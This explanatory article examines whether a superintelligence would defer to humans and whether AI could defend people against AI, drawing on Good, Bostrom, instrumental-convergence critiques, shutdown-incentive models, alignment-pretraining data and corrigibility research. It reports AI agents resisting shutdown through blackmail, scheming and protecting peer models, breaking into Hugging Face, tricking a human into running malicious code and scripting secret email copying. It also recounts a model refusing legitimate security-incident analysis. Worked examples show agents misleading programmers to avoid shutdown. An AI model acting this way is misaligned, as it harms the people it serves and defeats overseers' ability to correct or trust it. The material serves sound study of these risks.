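# Whether a superintelligence would defer to humans, and whether AI could defend people against AI

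## The two questions and the argument that joins them

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one. People have asked two questions about such a system since about 1960. Would it leave decisions to people once it could act without them? If not, could people use other AI systems to protect themselves from it?

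One argument connects the two questions. According to this argument, a very capable AI system may act on goals that people did not choose, and people could not stop it without help, so they would need AI systems of their own to defend them. But the defenders would also be AI systems, so whatever made the first one dangerous could make them dangerous too.

### The basic terms

A chess app shows on a small scale what "far more capable" means. It beats every human player, and a spectator can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. A superintelligence would have that sort of lead in almost all mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. American officials have lately used the word for much less capable systems.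 In mid-October 2026 the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued guidance on incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the guidance covers highly capable agents that companies already train and test.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards an outcome without a person choosing each one. If someone asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot lists some flights, whereas an agent compares the fares, pays with a stored card and moves a dentist's appointment that clashes with the trip. All major US banks already use agents, including in payments and wealth management, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One of the article's sources said that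 banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits.

An agent has principals, the people or bodies whose instructions it should follow, much as an employee has an employer. The principal of a bank's payments agent is the bank. But when the company that trained the underlying model has its own rules, the agent has more than one principal, and they can disagree.

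A misaligned system acts on goals that conflict with those of the people it should serve. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close. Some will learn to hang up on the hard cases, even if they don't dislike the customers. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence likewise would not have to be hostile to do great harm, since it could hurt people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. "Hostile" is still a convenient word for a system that people have to stop, whether or not it bears them malice.

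Deference means leaving a decision to one's principals and accepting it, even when one could act otherwise and judges differently. A solicitor thinks her client should settle. She could sign the papers that afternoon, but the client wants a trial, so she goes to trial. That is deference. Had she agreed with the client, her going to court would have revealed nothing about whether she defers, which is also why an AI system's obedience on easy requests is thin evidence. (Corrigibility is the narrower property of not resisting correction, retraining or shutdown, and not manipulating people out of them.)

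A defending AI is an AI system that people use to prevent, detect or stop harm by other AI systems. A modest example is a program that watches the bank's payments agent and freezes suspicious transfers.

### Good's machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out most of the parts of this argument early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He wrote that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

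Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for problems "created by their own existence". He had unemployment and overpopulation in mind, so this is a mild early version of the idea that AI could defend people against AI. In the same chapter, Good preferred a single machine controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several machines would come into conflict. But he thought that conflict was avoidable if America and Russia built the first two. The machines would hold a summit, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government, but such a merger would be a problem for anyone who hopes that one country's AI will protect it from another's.

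The famous statement of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opened with the claim that man's survival depended on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence usually cut the proviso, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. The proviso matters because, in Good's version, people learn how to control the machine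 from the machine itself. People now make the argument with two systems, one that threatens and one that protects, and much of the dispute is about whether this split gains anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the idea, *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. By then the press had begun to ask whether computers might save people from harm caused by computers. The site io9 ran Barrat's extract, in which he travels to Virginia to find out whether Good believed that a computer could save the world again, as the codebreaking machines had helped to do in the war. Good's assistant gave him a biographical note from 1998, which Good had never read out in public. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction". He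 thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five lines.

1. At least one very capable AI system will act on goals that people did not choose.
2. People without AI help could not stop it.
3. Other AI systems could stop it.
4. Those systems would act for people, and neither for themselves nor with the hostile system.
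5. So people should deliberately build and keep such systems.

Premise 5 is the conclusion, but it is numbered as a premise because people dispute it separately. It follows from the first four only if there is no better remedy, such as never building the dangerous system.

Deference bears on premises 1 and 4. If every superintelligence deferred to its principals, premise 1 would matter much less, because a system with odd goals that still accepted a human "no" would not need an opponent. (Principals with bad aims would be a different problem.) If no superintelligence could defer, premise 4 would fail for any defender that had to be a superintelligence itself. So the argument needs deference to fail in some systems and hold in others, and people have to know which are which before they rely on them. The defenders could instead be weaker or narrower than the system they guard against, which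 would make them easier to check, but premise 3 would then be harder to believe.

A single system from one careless developer would make Premise 1 true, so anyone who denies it has to argue either that no developer will build such a system or that very capable systems will not arrive. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the best-known person to deny it, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. AI researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

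Denying premise 2 means saying that ordinary means would be enough, such as engineers cutting the power, courts freezing accounts or, as a last resort, armies. The political scientist James Fearon comes closest to denying it. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. His subject is rivalry between states, so he denies the premise only by extension. Rendall and colleagues accept the premise, and compare people who expect to control a determined superintelligence to small children who expect to control an adult.

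Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, leans heavily towards both premises. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also explains why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He is speaking for himself, not the foundation, and his estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement.

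Premise 3 depends on how much defence costs compared with attack. If a hostile system spends one million dollars on an attack that costs fifty million to cancel, a friendly AI of equal skill is no help unless its side is fifty times as rich. Researchers call this relation the offence–defence balance, and people who deny premise 3 usually argue that it favours the attacker too strongly for any defender to keep up. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts including Steven Byrnes for the worry that AI could favour attackers. Byrnes wrote a 2022 essay on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AI.

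Premise 4 would fail if a defender won and then served itself, or if it sided with the system it should be stopping. The online essay *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* rejects the premise even though it grants that a superintelligent machine could outsmart a human supervisor or a simple program, and so would have to be inspected by another superintelligent machine. It compares trusting such machines to watch one another to trusting wolves to keep each other away from the sheep.

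The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects premise 5. He wants people to choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI, and someone who holds that view can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion.

If premise 1 or premise 2 is false, people don't need defenders, though they might want some anyway as insurance. Someone who rejects premise 3 or premise 4 instead thinks people still need defenders but can't rely on them. Good held roughly this view in 1998. Aguirre's refusal looks more attractive to someone who holds it than to someone who trusts the defenders.

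### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of its history the argument was about machines that nobody could test, until AI companies' own agents began to act without authorisation. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 5 August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen agents from OpenAI and Anthropic take unauthorised actions in tests, including trying to trick a human into running malicious code.

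More disclosures followed through the autumn. TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions from four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) between July and October, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The article's writer, an executive at a security firm, puts the true number above 80 by his own tally. On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported a further batch involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

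These incidents give premise 1 some support, with a qualification. OpenAI described the July actions as unintended by-products of models trying to solve a test, and on that account people had chosen the goal and the agents had found a method that nobody wanted. The incidents give premise 2 less support. TechRadar reports that a false tip which an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. But noticing a problem late is different from being unable to stop it, and none of these agents was a superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking in November, took the incidents as an early form of the larger problem and asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

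On 29 September, the Axios article *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that executives and researchers considered more AI the surest solution. A few days earlier, Axios had revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, while the public had heard of dozens. One executive explained the trouble with human rule-making by comparing it to parents trying to stop a teenager from sneaking out at night. The parents forbid leaving by the doors, the garage and the windows, but don't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. The executives therefore said that AI should help write the guardrails, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure systems and build safer training environments. Nvidia had just announced an open-source platform for monitoring and potentially quarantining agents, in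 an effort involving more than 100 other companies.

The executives' claim calls for some caution because Nvidia sells the chips that run both the agents and their monitors. Bomey and Sabin quote a market analyst who says that running security agents beside ordinary ones creates a new computing workload. Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't make the executives wrong, but their claim is mostly premise 3, applied to today's agents. The article has little on premise 4 beyond a closing remark that people will have to set the priorities and goals. The bulldozer problem applies to premise 4 too, because whoever instructs a defending AI also has to foresee what it might do.

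Bomey and Sabin's own example of AI investigating AI is a case of conflicting principals. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use American models to help analyse the attack but ran into their guardrails. Anthropic's Mythos was unavailable for the work because Anthropic had restricted how it responds to certain cybersecurity requests, to prevent misuse. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

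## Why a superintelligence might have goals of its own

The goals in premise 1, which people did not choose, could have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

People might state a goal badly, and a superintelligence might then pursue what they said instead of what they meant. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), imagines a powerful system with the objective that a person should be happy. The system might try to make that as likely as possible, and forcibly drugging the person would serve that end.

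Training might also produce a goal by accident. Developers adjust a modern system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into its code, and more than one goal can lead to the same good behaviour. A delivery robot trained in a building where every parcel goes to a room with a green door may learn to deliver parcels, or it may learn to go to green doors. Nobody will know which until it works in a building where the doors are a different colour.

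An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with another aim. A delivery robot needs power to deliver parcels, so it has a reason to stay near a charger, even though nobody told it to value electricity. It would have this reason even if its developers had stated its goal perfectly and it had learned that goal without error. Theorists have given instrumental goals the most attention because they may help predict what a system will do when its final goal (what it seeks for its own sake) is unknown.

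### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence and goals are like the orthogonal axes of a graph, where a point's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is worth wanting, but the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee this.

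Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease, so having it doesn't determine which goal a system pursues. If a system can search for good plans, its makers could change the goal without changing how it searches. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this definition. Someone who rejects it needs either a richer definition of intelligence or an account of how knowledge alone would change a system's goals.

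Moral knowledge might shape a superintelligence's goals, if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replies that a system could plan very well yet lack the ability to grasp those facts, or could have other desires strong enough to override the motivation they provide. He gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

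Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis covers only what is possible, not how many of the systems people actually build will have bad goals. Bostrom did add that a system that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He made this engineering claim before developers began training systems on vast amounts of human writing.

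Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that giving a machine human values is so hard. Some writers fear that people might leave one value out of a machine's goals, such as the dislike of boredom, and get a future in which the same pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares this mistake to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Systems that learn from many examples rarely make that kind of mistake, and the faces they generate nearly always have noses. A system that learned human values equally well might differ from a given person in its values no more than another person does.

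Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its real goals could be almost anything. The comparison with faces isn't reassuring in this case, because a system with odd goals might gain a great deal by faking good ones, while an image generator gains nothing by faking a face.

### Goals that serve almost any aim

The reason to fear a system whose only goal is to compute digits of pi comes from instrumental convergence rather than from orthogonality alone. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom, who has his own version of the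 argument, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

1. The system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. Certain things would raise its chance of success, for a wide range of goals and situations.
3. An intelligent system will probably recognise this.
4. So it will probably pursue those things.

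Bostrom lists five subgoals that would help a system pursue many different final goals. A system that keeps running can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goal, since a successor with another goal would work on something else. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal may matter more than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care about any particular copy. The system would also have reason to improve its own thinking, develop better technology and gather resources.

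Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources a system gathers. A system whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check that there were 32, and keep checking for as long as it had no better use for those resources and checking had no downside.

The list also explains why good behaviour might not last. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could cooperate with people for years because they maintain its computers. It would lose that reason to cooperate once it expected to calculate more digits without people. Its earlier cooperation would have given observers no warning of the change.

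Bostrom qualifies the thesis too. Intelligence has drawbacks, and an animal that no longer needs it may do better without it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. He also says that people don't yet understand how equally powerful rivals would change a superintelligence's reasons for acting.

Critics have focused on the step to line 4. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow both distinguish the claim that certain means would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take a lot of time and would probably fail. A system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish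 to build an empire first.

One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few has already assumed something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out assumptions of that kind. He has a point, but it may be weaker than he thinks, because one drawback of seeking power is the risk of failure, and greater skill lowers that risk whatever the agent wants.

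### A worked example with shutdown

In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and his co-authors published theorems about when the best course of action is the one that keeps more options open. For example, suppose an AI system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Nobody knows how much the system values any of the four outcomes, so assume the values are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties.

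Each of the four outcomes then has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of them require the system to stay on, so a system that pursues its best outcome will stay on three times in four. If n outcomes require staying on and one does not, the chance is n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

The example does not assume that the system wants to survive. Shutdown is better than any single one of the other outcomes half the time. Staying on is usually better than shutdown because it gives the system more chances to find something it values highly. Gallow shows the same effect with a game that offers a new prize each day and ends when the player takes one. A player with random tastes will almost certainly wait on the first day, because that day's prize is worth taking only if the player prefers it to all the later ones.

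The three-in-four figure assumes that the system can choose which of the three outcomes it gets by staying on. If chance picks among them with equal odds, the system must compare shutdown with their average, and the chance that staying on looks better falls to one in two when the distribution of values is symmetric. The figure also assumes that resisting shutdown doesn't reduce the value of the outcome. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and resisting shutdown subtracts 0.5, staying on is worthwhile in only about 27% of draws.

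Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's desires are random, then asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

A bias towards having choices can make a system less likely to survive. Suppose a system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a system with random desires is more likely to play.

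The bias towards keeping one's desires matters most for people who hope to correct a system after building it. In Gallow's simplest case, a system can keep its desires and choose between two outcomes, or change them and get one fixed outcome. Counting as in the shutdown example gives a two-in-three chance that it keeps them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, and so reject even this item on Bostrom's list.

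The strength of such a bias matters as much as whether it exists. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. An AI system might likewise want power, but not enough to exterminate anyone to get it.

### Whether training draws goals at random

Developers do not choose a system's goals at random. If training led 95% of systems to prefer shutdown to every other outcome, at most 5% would have a reason to resist it, however many outcomes staying on made possible. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. He sets this point aside for the sake of argument, which concedes a good deal to Bostrom. Turner later cautioned against reading his own theorems as forecasts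 about trained systems.

But goals that aren't random aren't necessarily safer. A developer who rewards a system for finishing long tasks is rewarding outcomes that the system can nearly always reach only if it stays on. Such training could push the chance of resistance to shutdown above three in four. Experiments are needed to find out which goals training actually instils.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied one possible source of accidental goals, the text about AI that models read. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, including film plots about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave might then behave that way when told it is an AI assistant.

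The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction. In one model's artificial documents, AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved well.

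All four models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, and the bad action had some instrumental appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
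|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AI had a much larger effect than stories about bad AI, and they worked better than removing text about AI. The difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. Under a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good stories made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

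The high figures of 45% and 51% may show that a model had no firm tendency, since guessing between two options would produce 50%. Oddly, after post-training, the model that had been trained on the extra bad stories did better than the model that had been trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from pursuing a goal over many steps, especially for models this small.

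Even so, about 1% of the training text cut the rate of bad choices to a fifth of its previous level. That is hard to reconcile with the view that an AI's goals are random. The result is encouraging for developers who choose training text carefully, but less so for everyone else, because one careless developer is enough to make premise 1 true.

### Whether having a goal makes a system a maximiser

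So far the argument has assumed that a system with a goal pursues it consistently. Grace thinks much of the argument depends on this assumption. The alarming kind of system is a utility maximiser, which ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale and always does whatever it expects to score best. Any advantage is useful to such a system. If one maximiser's goal is to make everything red and another's is to make everything a cube, they will fight over the energy they both need, even though everything could be a red cube.

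A system can tend towards an outcome without doing everything it can to bring it about. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents". A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, and a better one might also control the windows. A far more extreme system would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace argues that many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. One might tidy a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules, without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Another might run Walmart's strategy much as a person in that job would, without trying to devote all the universe's resources to Walmart.

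Grace also doubts that customers would want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers cause trouble whenever someone states a goal slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose less goal-directed systems.

Some theorists expect inconsistent systems to make themselves consistent, because inconsistency leaves them worse off. Grace grants that there would be some pressure to do this but questions where it would lead. A system might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears, and fixes it by rating the two equally, its preferences still run in a circle. Bostrom gives Grace some support, saying that an agent has little reason to remove its inconsistencies unless it expects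 to meet somebody clever enough to exploit them.

None of this shows that maximisers won't exist. Grace thinks people are already enough like maximisers to be alarming, and she presents her objections as gaps in the argument that someone may be able to fill.

Byrnes's post contains a reply to Grace, whom he doesn't mention. He asks how an AI system could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. It couldn't do so by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it picks the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate people, or it may search for actions that lead to a future it wants. He calls the second consequentialism.

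Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their ability from imitating people, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. But he thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already done. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented language, science and industry without outside instruction. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes claims that only consequentialism could keep such a process on course. By this argument, a superintelligence would have to be a consequentialist, whether or not it grew out of language models.

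He then argues that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness by default. Algorithms that search for the best way to meet an objective will use any means available and exploit loopholes in the objective, so a rule against lying becomes, in effect, a rule against getting caught lying.

Byrnes answers Grace's example of a house-tidying machine well. Such a machine could be safe and useful, but it would never invent a new physics. Grace's objection is stronger for the systems companies sell now than for a superintelligence. It is harder to show that a superintelligence would be ruthless. People search for ways to get what they want, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes credits this to evolved social instincts, and says that nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent. A commenter on the post suggests that a system built on imitation of people might keep human-like goals as further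 training made it better at reaching them. But the commenter still expects developers to produce a ruthless system by accident, unless they know exactly what they are doing or are very lucky.

### How much the prompt matters

Experiments can test whether current models protect themselves in general or mainly when someone has given them a goal to protect, but the results can't settle what a superintelligence would want.

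In earlier tests, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail and other covert acts to avoid shutdown. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published work suggesting that the prompts largely caused this behavior. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of the prompts had stressed how important it was to achieve the user's original goal. When the researchers left out such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost zero. They also noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

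Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has published examples of such wording. In one setting, the prompt gives a model the goal of advancing renewable energy worldwide. A stronger version tells the model to make sure it achieves the goal in the long term and adds, "Nothing else matters."

The DeepMind finding is evidence against the idea that current models always have a drive to survive. It is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will protect itself when shutdown would frustrate its goal. Telling a model that nothing else matters comes close to telling it to behave like Grace's maximiser. In these tests, people gave the models a badly stated goal, and the self-protection followed from that goal.

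*SchemeArena*, a separate study published in September 2026, found that a long-term goal could be enough to make AI agents scheme, which broadly means covertly pursuing an aim against the wishes of the people in charge. The study varied whether the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal and whether it put the agent under pressure. With a goal and no pressure, scheming rates were 74% for OpenAI's o1, 76% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 80% for two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3. Adding pressure raised these rates only slightly. There was some scheming even without a goal or pressure.

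These rates are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the DeepMind result, that the danger comes only from emphatic wording. However, *SchemeArena* counted scheming in general, while DeepMind looked at self-preservation. The models in *SchemeArena* were also old by the time it was published. *SchemeArena* predicts that scheming will depend less on prompts as agents become more goal-directed, because they may infer objectives from much fainter cues.

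Experiments on peer-preservation, in which models act to keep other models from being shut down, may already be an exception. The models disobeyed even though, according to the computer scientist who led the research, the prompts did not stress any goal.

The DeepMind finding is good news for companies that deploy agents, since they can leave such language out of their prompts. But it does less to undermine premise 1, because anyone with access to a capable model can tell it that nothing matters except its goal, and developers are trying to build agents that will pursue a goal for weeks.

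## What deference means and whether it would last

A system might let people overrule it even if they didn't choose its goals. Whether it would is hard to predict, because several other things look like deference until the system and its principals disagree.

### What looks like deference

Deferring to someone means leaving the decision with them, which is different from obeying them. Suppose a civil servant carries out every decision her minister makes, but chooses which files he reads beforehand. She obeys him without deferring, because many of the decisions are really hers. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription because the dose looks dangerous is disobeying the doctor, but she still defers if she explains why and doesn't hide the drug or lie about it.

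Corrigibility requires less than deference. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut costs, and the agent cancels a thousand suppliers' contracts overnight. In the morning, it lets the managers shut it down. The agent was corrigible, but it made a decision the managers would have wanted to make themselves.

Sharing people's values can even make a system less likely to defer to them. A father who loves his small daughter doesn't let her decide whether to run into the road. If a system wanted what people want and thought they were about to make a mistake by their own standards, it would have a similar reason to stop them. They would be glad of this if the system was right, but they couldn't overrule its mistakes.

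A system may comply because it is too weak to do otherwise, or because cooperating benefits it for now. Good evidence of deference therefore has to come from cases where a system disagrees with its principals and could get its way, but still lets them decide.

### Why a simple maximiser resists correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system with no incentive to resist correction, and they set four requirements for such a system.

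1. The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other systems. Any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

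Soares and colleagues reject the idea of getting such a system by penalising it for deceiving people or blocking the button. If the system still has a reason to mislead its programmers, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

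They then studied a smaller problem, in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button. It should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to, and it should build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

Suppose the programmers give the agent one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when they press the button. The normal work is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that they will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point from its normal work to mislead them, which cuts the chance to 10%, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its best choice depends on how many points it gets for shutting down.

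| Score for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Mislead them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets a low score for being shut down, it misleads its programmers so that it can keep working. If it gets a high score, it frightens them into pressing the shutdown button, perhaps by doing something harmful. It leaves them alone when shutdown and normal work are worth the same, but that balance is hard to keep. For example, if the agent wins the lottery, it has much more to lose from shutdown.

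Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives as compensation whatever it would have expected to gain if they hadn't. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to change the odds that they press it. Soares and colleagues tested a version of this and found two faults.

One fault concerns the systems the agent builds, such as software that controls heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation makes up for any loss from a bad shutdown.

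The other fault is that compensating an agent for shutdown can give it a reason to shut itself down when it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10 points, so the compensation for shutdown would also rise to 10. The agent builds the arm because it would then get 10 points either way. If it couldn't reach the button, it might plan to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

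Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They didn't expect real systems to have a shutdown button, but until someone could solve this simple problem, nobody would be close to solving the general one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, tried a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They gave the machine the aim of doing what a person wanted, but left it unsure what that was. The machine could then treat the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it had misjudged her wishes.

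For example, a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers from the attic. There is a 60% chance that the papers are junk, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that they are letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −20. The robot can throw them out at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

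- Throwing them out at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges correctly.

The robot waits, and it doesn't need a special score for shutdown to do so. A working switch serves its goal because she will use it only when throwing out the papers would be a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the machine than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof depends on the person's choice carrying information about the action. If she pressed the switch at random, the machine would have no reason to protect it.

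Now suppose the robot has looked at the papers and is 98% sure they are junk, while the owner makes the right decision only 90% of the time.

- Throwing them out at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4.
- Waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.78.

The robot stops deferring because its owner is now more likely to save a box of junk by mistake than to rescue her letters. With these payoffs and an owner who is right 90% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 94.7% sure the box is junk. If it were 98% sure, it would defer only to an owner who was right more than about 96% of the time.

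The flat 90% is a simplification, because in the paper's own model people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The same trade-off still appears in that model, but it isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

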